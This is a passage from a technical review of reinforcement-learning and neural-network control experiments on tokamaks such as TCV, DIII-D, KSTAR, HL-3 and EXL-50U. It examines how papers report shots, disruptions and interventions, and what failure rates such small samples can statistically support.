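A separate neural network predicted disruptions in high-current experiments. Nam and colleagues report that its warnings came early enough for gas injection when plasmas unexpectedly dropped out of H-mode or became too dense. Because the network triggers the emergency shutdown, a false alarm would cause an abort.

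Nam and colleagues do not link either system to the shots described by Seo, Kim or Rothstein. Kim and colleagues do not mention disruption warnings or mitigation in their main text or methods, and neither do Rothstein and colleagues. It is therefore unclear whether these protections were active.

The overview also describes learned feedback at the divertor. One controller used a neural network to guide nitrogen injection, which cools the exhaust before it reaches the wall. Another controlled the position of the region where the exhaust radiates most of its energy. Nam and colleagues report stable control of this position in multiple shots, but do not say how many or mention any interventions.

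Nam and colleagues' overview of the 2023 and 2024 campaigns does not describe any controller as using reinforcement learning in closed loop. Seo's thesis had presented real-time feedback as a future step, and in October 2026 Adishchev and colleagues still cited the 2021 and 2022 planning papers for KSTAR. These sources do not rule out closed-loop experiments in 2025 or 2026.

### Reported events by paper

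The first two rows cover learned plans.

| Paper | What was controlled | Shots | Interventions reported | Disruptions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feedforward Beta Control In The Kstar Tokamak By Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Normalized pressure | Number not in abstract | Not applicable | Not in abstract |
| *Tokamak operation trajectory design with deep reinforcement learning in KSTAR*, several targets | Pressure, q95 and internal inductance | Number not in abstract | Not applicable | Not in abstract |
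| Kim and colleagues | Distribution of current among edge-control coils | 1 with a learned model (31873) | Possible clipping at coil limits | 0, according to Snipes and colleagues |
| Rothstein and colleagues | Aim of one microwave mirror | 1 shown under feedback; total not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nam and colleagues, divertor control | Nitrogen injection; position of the radiating region | Multiple; total not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

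## What happened when machine learning planned the end of the shot?

Ramp-down papers give the best disruption figures in this literature because how the plasma ends is their main result. They usually report the plasma current and stored energy at the moment the machine loses the plasma, so failed and successful shots are measured the same way. Many papers on heating or pressure control don't report how their shots ended. Researchers have tested learned ramp-down plans in nine shots on TCV and 41 on DIII-D.

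"Disruption" has a slightly different meaning in this work, because even a good ramp-down ends with the loss of the plasma. Allen Wang, who led the TCV study, says in MIT's *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* that "we call it a disruption when the plasma goes away at high energy". His team aimed to reduce the current to 40 kA and the stored energy to 0.5 kJ. They based the current target on ITER, where a 15 MA plasma should be able to end harmlessly at 3 MA.

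### How the TCV team planned a ramp-down

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, first needed a fast simulator. Earlier neural-network models of plasmas had often required thousands of shots of training data. The TCV team had 311 ramp-downs for training, and only five came from the high-performance plasmas they wanted to control. They therefore wrote some of the physics into the model and used neural networks for the parts that are hard to calculate. The stored energy, W, follows a simple balance:

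dW/dt = −W/τ + heating by the plasma current − radiation + beam and microwave heating

The confinement time, τ, describes how well the plasma holds its energy. The model calculates it from a conventional formula, with an adjustment for H-mode, and multiplies the result by a neural-network correction that must stay between 0.75 and 1.25. Other networks estimate how much the plasma radiates and how much its current heats it. A similar equation tracks the density.

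On 131 ramp-downs held back from training, the model's predictions were usually within tens of percent of the measurements, although the worst 5% could be far off. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues gave their policy only the time as input, not measurements (a = π(t)), so training produced a fixed schedule for the plasma current, beam power, elongation and minor radius (half the plasma's width). The reward penalized time spent before reaching the goal, any remaining current and energy, and crossing limits associated with disruptions.

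One of these limits explains why a fast ramp-down is difficult. The Greenwald fraction compares the plasma's density with an approximate upper limit:

f = nπa²/I

Here n is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the minor radius in metres and I is the current in megaamperes. If the current halves before the density or size changes, f doubles. The plasma loses particles fairly slowly, so a rapid drop in current can push it over the limit. The reward included a small penalty for f above 0.8 and one 50 times larger for f above 1.

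Because the schedule was fixed, it had to suit a range of possible plasmas. The team tested each candidate schedule on many simulated plasmas with different starting conditions and physics, half starting in H-mode and half in L-mode. They penalized a schedule only if its chance of crossing a limit exceeded 5%, because one that avoided every limit in every simulation would probably be too slow.

### Nine shots and a small statistical test

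The team improved the plans by retraining the model and producing new ones after shots 81635, 81745, 81751 and 81830. Each update took less than ten hours of computing.

| Shot | Plan | How the plasma ended |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Baseline, without machine learning | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First learned plan | Reached the goal, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Learned plans, used to fix a software fault | Not described in the text |
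| 81751 | Learned plan, with the fault fixed | Vertical displacement event |
| 81830 | Learned plan that allowed for errors in the plasma's position | Low current and energy |
| 82875, 82876 | Retrained plans | Below 40 kA, without a disruption |
| 82877, 82878 | Plans for a 170 kA plasma | Below 40 kA, without a disruption |

The software fault, which was in TCV's existing control system, caused poor control of the plasma's radial position and shape in shot 81635. The team used the next two shots to fix it. This report counts shot 81635 as a disruption because Wang and colleagues describe it as one, but it was much less serious than the baseline disruptions because the plasma had already reached the target current and energy.

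The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. They used at least three different plans, so they did not test the same plan five times. Five successes in a row could also still occur with a failure rate of several tens of percent.

To check whether the improvement could be due to chance, the team used the Mann–Whitney U test. It compares every shot in one group with every shot in the other and counts how often each group has the better result. The control group was the five earlier high-performance ramp-downs in the database. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the learned plans had no effect. Wang and colleagues' preprint gives the values:

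| Learned-plan shots included | p-value for final current | p-value for final energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, without the debugging shots | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| All nine | 0.12 | 0.0020 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the improvement in energy is significant with or without the debugging shots, but the improvement in current is significant only without them.

All four values match an exact one-sided test with five control shots. If that is how the team calculated them, the seven learned-plan shots ended at lower energy than the control shots in 34 of 35 pairings, and at lower current in 30 of 35. Adding the two debugging shots changes the result for current to 32 of 45, so those two ended at higher current than the controls in eight of their ten pairings and probably lost the plasma at high current. A two-sided test, which also allows for learned plans making things worse, would double the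 0.024 to 0.048, only just below the threshold.

Leaving out the debugging shots is reasonable when judging the plans, because the fault was not in the machine learning, but they still count as attempts. Of the nine shots attempted, five ended well, one disrupted after reaching the goal, one had a vertical displacement event, and two probably ended badly because of a software fault.

Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because the groups are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts as uncontrolled conditions, including the state of its walls, change. The main text and a figure caption also define the control group differently: one uses a minimum normalized pressure (βN) of 2, the other 1.5. The p-values are consistent with a group of five, but the published text does not make clear which minimum is correct.

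The test also treats the learned plans as a single method, although the team kept changing them. Changing them made sense because machine time was scarce, but it means the nine shots record the method's development and don't provide an estimate of how often the final version fails.

### How a small position error led to a VDE

The plan for shot 81751 assumed perfect control. The vertical instability of the planned shape had a tolerable growth rate, but the real gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the planned one. That error increased the growth rate about tenfold, and the shot ended in a VDE.

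The simulator had not included such errors, so nothing in training discouraged a shape that was so sensitive to them. After the shot, the team added random gap errors to the simulated plasmas, so that a plan had to work even when the plasma was slightly out of place.

The redesigned plan for shot 81830 reduced the plasma's minor radius less than before, and the spikes in growth rate disappeared. Shot 82875, after another round of training, is the clearest comparison with 81751. Its gap errors were similar but barely affected the growth rate. Wang and colleagues think this was mainly because the outer gap was smaller. When the plasma unexpectedly moved outwards, it was closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilize it.

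The plasma in 82875 was more elongated (taller relative to its width) than the one in 81751, which alone would have suggested the opposite result. The plan for 81751 was worse for the real machine, although it would have been better with perfect control, because 81751 had the lower growth rate when there was almost no gap error.

The team also tested both plans in calculations with errors of 1.5 cm in the minor radius, and the growth rate was lower for 82875 in almost every case. This supports their explanation, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because they used the same physics calculation to train the model. The two shots also differed in other ways, since the team had retrained the model on new data between them. Even so, the link between the gap error and the sudden rise in growth rate makes their account of the VDE convincing.

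### Predicting a plasma with 20% more current

The final two shots tested whether the model could handle a plasma outside its training data. The team raised the flat-top current from 140 to 170 kA, a level at which TCV had no ramp-down data in this high-performance scenario. They designed the plan and made their predictions before the shots, so they could not adjust the model to fit the results, but they published the predictions only afterward.

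In one JET scenario, a similar increase in current, of about 15%, raised the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

In shot 82878, the stored energy and density largely stayed within the predicted range. The plasma's shape was harder to control, and the plasma left H-mode earlier than expected, but the shot ended safely. Shot 82877 was a harder test because the plasma lost some of its beam heating and had a tearing mode at the start of the ramp-down. The simulator included neither problem. The measurements differed more from the predictions, but the plasma still ended at a current below 40 kA without a disruption.

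The beam failure is an equipment fault under the counting rules, so the shot's success depended on the plan having enough margin. Two shots are too few to show how often that margin would be enough, and Wang and colleagues list hardware failures among the problems future plans need to cover.

They also observe that the plans were fairly simple, all cutting the beam power quickly at first and then more slowly. A human expert with access to the same simulator might have found similar plans, so the fast simulator may have contributed more than the reinforcement learning.

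### Learning from 41 ramp-downs on DIII-D

In *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns via probabilistic machine learning*, Mehta, Barr and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the quality of a ramp-down without simulating the plasma's evolution. The models used nine numbers: the delay, rate and duration of the changes in plasma current, beam power and elongation.

The team trained the first models on 1,173 past DIII-D shots. They then used Bayesian optimization to choose new designs, as the DynaBO team later did. The score accounted for the current and energy at the end of the plasma and any fall in the safety factor during the ramp-down.

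Over eight days of experiments in 2022, the team tested 16 designs in 41 shots. They ran these "piggyback" tests at the end of other scientists' experiments, which gave them far more shots than they could normally expect but no control over the plasma each test started with. They analysed 29 of the 41 shots.

| Group | Shots analysed | Average current at disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Learned designs | 29 | 134 kA |
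| Other shots from the same experiments | 25 | 389 kA |
| DIII-D shots since 2015 | 11,047 | 336 kA |

Mehta and colleagues do not give a separate number of disrupted shots, because their definition of a disruption covers almost any ending. They mark a disruption at the start of the final rapid fall in current, however little current remains. Their figures therefore measure how severe the ending was, not how often disruptions occurred, and the table does not show that the learned designs failed in all 29 shots.

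The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.027 for the difference in current between the learned designs and other shots from the same experiments. The team had not chosen a significance threshold in advance. The final current tended to fall over the campaign, which suggests that the designs improved, but the overall score showed no clear trend.

The 12 missing shots are a larger concern. Mehta and colleagues say they removed shots with missing data, and some experimental shots failed their data checks. When preparing the historical data, they also excluded shots that disrupted before the ramp-down or in its first 50 milliseconds. If they applied that rule to the new shots, it could have removed some of the worst failures. They do not state how many shots they excluded for each reason.

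The missing shots probably do not explain the whole improvement. Their final current would have to average about 824 kA to raise the average for all 41 shots to the DIII-D figure of 336 kA. That is possible, since some of the plasmas started with currents as high as 1.6 MA, but those would be very poor results.

Differences between the starting plasmas are harder to rule out. In one comparison, control shot 191544 disrupted at high current, while 191547 and 191548 ended well with learned designs. The control plasma already had an instability that the other two did not, so the learned designs may have had an easier task. In each experiment, the team also tried new designs only after producing plasmas that lasted until the planned ramp-down.

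Shot 192244 had the worst result among the analysed learned designs. As its current fell, the Greenwald fraction rose and the plasma disrupted. A comparable control shot, 192252, disrupted at about 700 kA after a different instability. Mehta and colleagues call 192244 a mild failure because it ended at a much safer current. Their designs did not control the density, and they suggest adding density control in future work.

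### Plans that nobody could override

Both teams fixed their plans before the ramp-down and left feedback to the machines' existing control systems, whereas the TCV network of Degrave and colleagues worked from live measurements. These 50 shots therefore give no information about how often a supervisor would override a learned feedback controller.

Neither paper reports that a protection system ended a ramp-down early. The TCV team programmed the beam power through SAMONE, the machine's supervisory control system, but does not state whether SAMONE's procedures for abnormal events were active.

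The disruption results can't be assumed to apply to feedback control. A feedback controller might have responded to the lost beam power in shot 82877, for better or worse. Wang, So and colleagues compared a fixed plan with a learned feedback policy in an earlier simulation of SPARC, a tokamak under development in the United States. The fixed plan significantly exceeded a limit linked to vertical stability near the end of the ramp-down, while the feedback policy largely stayed within it. Feedback could therefore reduce disruptions but also create more opportunities for intervention. According to MIT's *ML-Driven Trajectory Design and Active Disruption Avoidance*, researchers are still exploring closed-loop use on machines such as TCV.

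## How much of what happened in the control room reaches the papers?

Federico Felici, a physicist at the Swiss institute that operates TCV, is a lead author of the 2022 paper on neural-network magnetic control. In Live Science's *Nuclear fusion is one step closer with new AI breakthrough*, he said that AI controlled about 100 TCV shots over several days. The paper presents seven main shots, roughly one in fourteen of that total, and parts of some others. TCV usually runs 30 to 35 shots a day, so 100 shots would take about three days of machine time.

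No published source breaks the 100 shots down into those that reached handover, ran to their planned end or disrupted. The 90 or so shots not in the paper may have gone well. Felici said the team wanted a variety of plasma shapes and conditions, so many of them were probably variations on the published ones. His figure of 100 is a round number from an interview, and it is unclear from the article whether it includes shots that failed before the handover.

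### Early shots in the team's talks

In a 2023 talk on behalf of Degrave and colleagues, Brendan Tracey of Google DeepMind showed two early TCV shots, 66308 and 66725, on a slide about reward design. The slide lists the goals in order: keep the plasma alive, stabilize its location, then control its shape. Shot 66308 is labeled "0.024s real time" and shot 66725 "0.55s real time".

The labels, 24 milliseconds for the first network and 0.55 seconds for a better one, more likely give the length of plasma time in a slowed-down video clip than the time the plasma survived. The slides never define them, and a much later shot, 70361, which Tracey used to illustrate successful position control, is also labelled 0.55 seconds. A clip might be short because the plasma disappeared or because the speaker needed only that stretch, so neither number can go into a count of disruptions or of seconds under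 learned control.

Shot 70599, the unheated test in the 2022 paper, came almost 3,900 shots after 66725, which is at least 110 days of operation at TCV's usual pace. So the team developed its controllers over a much longer period than the "several days" of experiments might suggest. It is unclear whether Felici's 100 shots include the early shots.

Tracey described the move from simulator to machine with "Deployment mostly just worked!" On the same slide, Tracey reported that the team needed several iterations of the reward to achieve stability and had to upgrade the simulator before it had a successful controller. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also describes trial and error, which ended with one reward function that worked "for most cases".

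These statements are compatible if the poor versions failed in simulation and never reached TCV, or if the team ran a network on the machine, saw it perform poorly and trained a replacement. The slides do not show which happened more often.

Degrave and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot" because they did not tune the networks on TCV, but that would also be true of a tenth network trained after nine disappointing shots.

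### How shots and seconds drop out of the record

The most obvious form of selection is the choice of demonstration shots. Its effect is hard to measure on a real machine, but a simulation study illustrates it well. Adishchev and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the DIII-D shape controllers, trained a network to guide a simulated plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST. The network had to raise the current, form two X-points and hold that shape until the end of a 1.2-second run.

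Adishchev and colleagues plot three example runs, and in all three the plasma kept its X-points to the end. They also ran 1,024 different targets once each and recorded why each run stopped. Only 58% of those runs reached the end in the required shape. One of the three examples had a target current of 323 kA, but only 28% of the runs with targets between 300 and 350 kA succeeded. The researchers believe that many of the failed targets are physically or technically out of reach without extra heating. Even so, a reader who saw only the three examples would not know how often the network failed at high current.

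The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The team counts a run as successful if the X-points formed at all, which gives 86% for the same 1,024 runs.

Starting the count at handover also excludes shots in which the plasma fails before the network takes control. Excluding them is fair because the network wasn't yet in control, but it hides the number of attempts unless the team reports it separately. In the basic TCV demonstration, the published errors start 12.8 milliseconds after handover, by which time the network had issued 128 sets of commands.

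Researchers can also choose which part of the control window to score. Subbotin and colleagues based their error statistics for 11 DIII-D shots on the last 100 milliseconds of learned control in each, to exclude transient effects. That makes sense for measuring how accurately a network holds a steady shape, but it leaves out the takeover, when the network replaces another controller and has to correct any initial error. It would not hide every failure, because the last 100 milliseconds would include the loss if a network had lost its plasma. By contrast, the average X-point error for TCV shot 77505 covers only time before the network lost control.

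When a shot goes wrong, the team has to decide which system was at fault. Seo and colleagues attributed the end of DIII-D shot 193282 to a loss of current control that the network did not cause, and they may well be right. But researchers rarely examine how much other systems contributed to a successful shot. In DIII-D shot 201381, for example, the machine's fast vertical loop helped to hold the plasma while the learned controller shaped it. If researchers look for outside causes only when a shot fails, the learned controller's record will look better than it was.

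The last form of selection is leaving out limits and fallback controllers. If the plasma in shot 193277 had survived, Seo and colleagues would have had much less reason to mention the power limit, even if it had blocked just as many requests. Papers are therefore most likely to omit interventions in successful shots.

### The case for showing only a few shots

Felici described the TCV work to Live Science as a kind of "proof of principle", which requires only one success. Nobody had tried to hold two plasma droplets in TCV before this work, and one shot that held them for 200 milliseconds proves that a network can do it, however many earlier attempts failed.

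Journals also limit the length of papers, and few readers want to study 100 similar shots. Several teams did publish failures they could have left out, including shots 77505, 193277 and 193282.

This is a good defence of a claim that something is possible, but some of the papers claim more. Degrave and colleagues write that their networks "reliably transfer onto TCV", and Subbotin and colleagues write that theirs reached their targets "from the first discharge". Reliability is how often something works, so a reader needs the number of attempts to assess it.

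Lack of space is a weaker excuse, because a team could report in one sentence how many shots it attempted, how many reached handover and how many disrupted. Longer records can go in a supplement, and the 2022 paper already came with a separate archive of data files.

These teams deserve credit for publishing their failures, but the published failures may not be typical. In each of the three shots, the team could identify a likely cause, which made the failure worth describing. A disruption with no obvious cause teaches readers less and is harder to write up. Present reporting habits also make teams that are open about failures look worse. Tracey and colleagues have a disruption on record because they described one, while the entry for the 2022 paper is "not stated". This doesn't show that the earlier networks were safer.

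### A nearly complete account from HL-3

Experiments on two Chinese machines show how much reporting practices can vary. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to command the voltages of 17 magnetic coils every millisecond. They had to share shots with other teams, so the network took over only at 1.6 seconds, after those teams had finished their experiments with external heating.

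| Shot series | Shot numbers in series | Shots with learned control | Control windows | After the return to conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6691–6698 | 8 | 3 | 100 ms each | Frequent disruptions; number not stated |
| 12777–12781 | 5 | 3 | 100, 260 and 400 ms | No disruptions |

The two series cover 13 shot numbers. The network ran in six of them, and a supplementary figure shows the plasma current in the other seven. Readers can therefore see how many shots the team attempted and how many reached handover, which they cannot do for most of the experiments on TCV, DIII-D and KSTAR. They can also add up the time under learned control, which comes to just over one second.

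Wu and colleagues openly report problems in the first series. HL-3's fast vertical control was still under development, and only three plasmas lasted beyond 1.6 seconds. After the planned return to conventional control, the conventional system often could not suppress the resulting voltage variations, and the plasma disrupted. They attribute these disruptions to that system's limited capability.

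The second series supports that explanation, because the team used the same network with a mature vertical control system and had no disruptions. However, they also lengthened the transitions between controllers from 10 to 30 milliseconds, which might have solved the problem by itself. The learned controller also determined the state of the plasma and the coil voltages at the moment of return, so it may have contributed to the earlier disruptions. Under the counting rules, those disruptions belong in a separate note and don't count toward the learned controller's rate.

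In shot 12777, the team froze the coil voltages for 30 milliseconds after learned control ended. The plasma's current and shape began to oscillate, which shows that the plasma needed active control. The freeze was a planned test, so it is neither an intervention nor an abort. It is also a rare attempt to check that a learned controller was doing something useful.

The main gap is that Wu and colleagues do not report how often the system clipped voltage commands. It clipped any command that differed from the previous one by more than 20 volts, to protect the hardware. In the 400-millisecond window of shot 12781, the network issued about 6,800 individual voltage commands, and anywhere from none to a large share of them could have been clipped.

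Selection also affected the training, because the team built its simulator only from successful shots with a flat top of at least half a second, 832 in all. A simulator built from few failed plasmas has little basis for predicting how a plasma fails, so the network may have had little chance to learn which commands lead to a disruption.

### Adjacent windows on EXL-50U

EXL-50U is a spherical tokamak, a compact design whose plasma is shaped more like a cored apple than a ring. In August 2026, its operators published the first results of learned vertical control on the machine. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adjust the voltage of the coil that keeps the plasma from drifting up or down.

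The network and the machine's conventional controller were compared within the same seven shots. In each shot, the conventional controller was scored from 450 to 550 milliseconds and the network from 550 to 650 milliseconds. Both typically kept the average vertical error between 1 and 5 mm, and the network used less voltage in all seven.

This design compares neighbouring parts of one shot, which avoids much of the variation between shots with the same settings. It also scores the network on the moments just after it took over, which the DIII-D statistics leave out.

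However, the conventional controller always went first, so any change in the plasma over those 200 milliseconds could favour one controller. A shot also had to last until 650 milliseconds to provide both scores, so the comparison would have excluded any shot in which either controller lost the plasma earlier. The method therefore measures how accurately the controllers work while the plasma lasts, but not how often they lose it.

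The choice of comparison window can exclude a period of weaker control. In shot 20177, the network controlled the plasma from 550 to 750 milliseconds, but the comparison covers only the first half of that period. In the second half, the plasma current ramped down, the plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues plot this second half and discuss it as a weakness of the controller. They describe the large movement after 750 milliseconds as outside the period for which they claim control.

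The paper reports stable control in "more than ten" shots but does not give the exact number. It calls the seven scored shots representative without explaining how they were chosen. It also does not state how any of the learned-control shots ended. This omission is notable because 95 of 251 shots (38%) in an earlier period on this machine disrupted, and 77% of the disruptions with an identified cause were VDEs. For a controller meant to prevent VDEs, how each shot ended would have been at least as informative as the error in millimetres.

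### Could an outsider recount the events?

The machines' records might include any events the papers leave out. Access to those records varies, and what the teams release is usually better suited to checking a figure than to counting events.

Degrave and colleagues released the TCV data behind the figures in their paper. An outsider can use them to recalculate the tracking errors or look for a sudden loss of current in the plotted period. The data do not cover the shots that the team left out.

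The code for the DIII-D tearing-mode experiment is easier to obtain than the data. PlasmaControl, the team's GitHub page, lists the scripts for training the prediction model and the controller as public. According to the project's description on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, some scripts need DIII-D data that the project does not include, and readers should apply to become DIII-D users to get it. An outsider could use the code to train a similar network, but it contains no record of what the real network did in the control room.

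A registered DIII-D user could probably identify which plasmas disrupted by checking the plasma current for every shot number in the session, including the undescribed shots 193278 and 193279. Counting interventions would be harder, because the user would also need a record of the network's outputs before any limits were applied.

Wu and colleagues offer their data and code on reasonable request, so the team decides whether to share them. Neither the preprint by Subbotin and colleagues nor the EXL-50U paper has a data statement.

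| Paper | Learned-control shots run | Learned-control shots presented | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | About 100, according to Felici | 7 main shots | Data behind the figures |
| Seo and colleagues | Not stated in the text | 4 | Code public; data for DIII-D users |
| Subbotin and colleagues | Not stated | At least 14 | No statement in the preprint |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 | 6 | On request |
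| Xing and colleagues | More than 10 | 7 scored | No statement |

### What a paper would need to report

A team could provide everything a reader needs to calculate an intervention rate in a supplementary table with one row per shot, plus a short note on its methods. Together they would need to cover:

1. Every shot number in the session, including shots in which the plasma never formed or learned control never began.
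2. The version of the controller, and the planned and actual times at which it started and stopped.
3. Every limit, interlock and fallback controller that could override the learned controller, with its settings.
4. The number of commands that each of these changed or blocked, with a zero where there were none.
5. The reason learned control ended and the way the shot ended, even if a conventional controller was in charge by then.
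6. The rule for choosing which shots to show and which time windows to score.

Wu and colleagues already report the first item and most of the second. Their account of HL-3 mainly lacks the number of clipped commands and the number of disruptions after the return to conventional control. The table for the 2022 TCV experiments would have about 100 rows.

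## What rates can so few shots support?

The table lists the reported counts by machine and paper, with a zero only where researchers reported that no such event occurred. The only reported abort was in TCV shot 87970 (Wang et al., 2026).

| Machine | Paper | Shots | Shots with an intervention | Shots with a disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Degrave and colleagues | 7 | Not stated | Not stated |
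| TCV | Tracey and colleagues | 4 | Not stated | 1 |
| TCV | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| TCV | Wang and colleagues, 2025, ramp-down plans | 9 | Not applicable | 2; two more shots not described |
| DIII-D | Seo and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| DIII-D | Subbotin and colleagues | At least 14 | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Char and colleagues, feedback | 2 | Not stated | 1 |
| DIII-D | Char and colleagues, learned plan | 1 | Not applicable | Not stated |
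| DIII-D | *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* | Total not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Rothstein and colleagues, conference summary | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025 | 11, including the reference | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Sonker, Capone and colleagues, 2025, learned plans | 8, from the same session | Not applicable | Not stated |
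| DIII-D | Sonker and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | Not stated | Not stated |
| DIII-D | Mehta and colleagues, ramp-down plans | 41 | Not applicable | Severity reported, not a count |
| KSTAR | Seo's learned plans, 2021 and 2022 | Not in the abstracts | Not applicable | Not in the abstracts |
| KSTAR | Kim and colleagues, edge control | 1 | Not stated; possible clipping | 0 |
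| KSTAR | Rothstein and colleagues, mirror aiming | 1 shown | Not stated | Not stated |
| KSTAR | Nam and colleagues, divertor control | Multiple | Not stated | Not stated |

Adding up the columns would give a meaningless rate. Five of the learned-feedback rows have a number in the last column, and together they contain 5 disruptions in 15 shots, or 33%. Counting the Degrave and Subbotin papers, which give no number, as zero would make the total 5 in 36, or 14%. The first figure is probably too high, because four of those five papers had a disruption to report. The second assumes that no disruptions occurred in shots for which nobody has published a count. The tasks also differ too much to combine, since a network that holds the whole plasma in place has many more ways to lose it than one that aims a mirror.

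### Intervals for a handful of shots

If a controller has the same chance, p, of losing the plasma in every shot, and the shots are independent, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of p compatible with the observed number of losses. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the value of p at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time.

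For one disruption in four shots, the two ends come from these equations:

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.6%

(1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p = 81%

This result is consistent with a network that loses anywhere from 1% to 80% of its plasmas. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −17% to 67%. A negative disruption rate is impossible, so counts this small need the exact method.

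| Shots | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tracey and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| Seo and colleagues, shots described | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| Seo and colleagues, if 193278 and 193279 were also learned-control shots without a disruption | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| Char and colleagues, feedback | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| TCV ramp-down plans that ended badly, or probably did | 4 of 9 | 14% to 79% |

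These counts assume that a shot with no reported disruption did not disrupt, which is probably true in most cases but not certain. Missing reports are a bigger problem for interventions. One of the four DIII-D shots in the tearing-mode session had a reported intervention, but the true number could be anything from one to four. An interval calculated from the reported counts accounts for chance but does not cover unreported events.

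When no failures have occurred, a one-sided bound is more useful. It is the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. The last five TCV ramp-downs all ended well. For n = 5, the exact upper bound is 45%, but the rule of three gives 60% because it only works well for about 30 shots or more.

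The 45% upper bound on the ramp-down plans' failure rate is too low. The five shots are those that came after the last failure, so by definition none of them failed. The bound would be valid if, after shot 81751, the team had frozen its method and decided to run exactly five more shots, but it retrained the model after the first of the five.

ITER can accept disruptions in fewer than 5% of pulses at its full current of 15 MA, according to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques*. Showing a rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 shots in a row without a disruption, or about two days of machine time at TCV's usual pace. A single disruption raises that requirement to 93 shots. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 shots in a row without a disruption, or nine or ten days.

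A good controller could easily fail this test. With a true disruption rate of 1%, it would have only a 55% chance of completing 59 shots without a disruption. A pass on TCV also would not show that the same method meets ITER's limit, because the two machines' plasmas are so different.

### Shots from the same day are not independent

Shots from one session share walls, sensor calibration, operators and any undetected faults. In the TCV ramp-downs, for example, one software fault affected the first three learned-plan shots, so their poor results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

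Good results can cluster for the same reason. Four of the five successful ramp-downs at the end of the series took place on the last day of the experiment. If the walls were in good condition that day, all four shots benefited.

Statisticians often allow for this by estimating how many independent shots a group is worth:

effective shots = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of shots in the session, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, the four shots from the final day would count as 1.6 independent shots. The run of five would count as 2.6, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 45% to about 68%.

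The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because estimating ρ requires many sessions with the same controller and these experiments had a few at most. Even a weak correlation matters in a long series. If shots were independent, six days with ten clean shots each would put the rate below 5%. With a ρ of 0.1, those 60 shots would be equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to 9%.

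Fixing faults between shots, as the ramp-down team did, also changes the failure rate during the series. The interval then describes the average failure rate of several controller versions, some of which have since been replaced.

### Does a shot with many control cycles count for more?

Seo and colleagues argue that their shots deserve more weight than shots in an ordinary experiment, writing that "our results are more important than one would expect". Normally the settings stay fixed during a shot, so each shot is a single data point. Their network kept adjusting the beams and the plasma's shape, so each shot contained many control cycles.

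The argument works for studying how the network changes the beam power as the estimated tearability rises, because one shot can contain many examples. It doesn't work for disruptions, because each shot can have at most one.

Counting control cycles instead of shots does not tighten the bound on the failure rate. The faster TCV controllers issue commands 10,000 times a second, so five clean one-second windows would contain 50,000 cycles without a failure. If the cycles were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.006% per cycle. Over the 10,000 cycles of the next one-second shot, that gives an upper bound of 45%, the same as counting five clean shots.

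The real TCV data lead to much the same result. In the three 2023 shots with a known run time (77621, 77501 and 77505), networks ran for a total of 2.58 seconds, or about 25,800 cycles, with one disruption. The exact interval based on cycles implies that between 1% and 88% of one-second shots would disrupt. Counting one disruption in three shots gives 0.8% to 91%. Counting cycles instead of shots barely narrows the interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of disruptions.

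The cycles are not independent either, because each command acts on almost the same plasma as the one before. A TCV plasma holds its energy for about 20 milliseconds, according to *Plasma State Monitoring and Disruption Characterization using Multimodal VAEs*, and the network issues 200 sets of commands in that time. Some properties change even more slowly. The distribution of current inside the plasma takes about 0.6 seconds to settle in the ITER baseline scenario on DIII-D, according to *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation* (Bardoczi, Richner and colleagues, 2024).

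The argument is stronger if it is based on time. Bardoczi and colleagues studied 144 shots in this scenario and found that tearing modes started at random, at a nearly constant rate per second, so a plasma that survives for five seconds is stronger evidence than one that survives for one. The number of cycles is irrelevant, since a controller running ten times as fast would produce ten times as many in the same plasma.

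### The DIII-D comparison before and after learned control

The strongest statistical case for a learned feedback controller comes from the same DIII-D session. All but one of the shots taken before the team began using learned control disrupted, but only two disrupted afterward.

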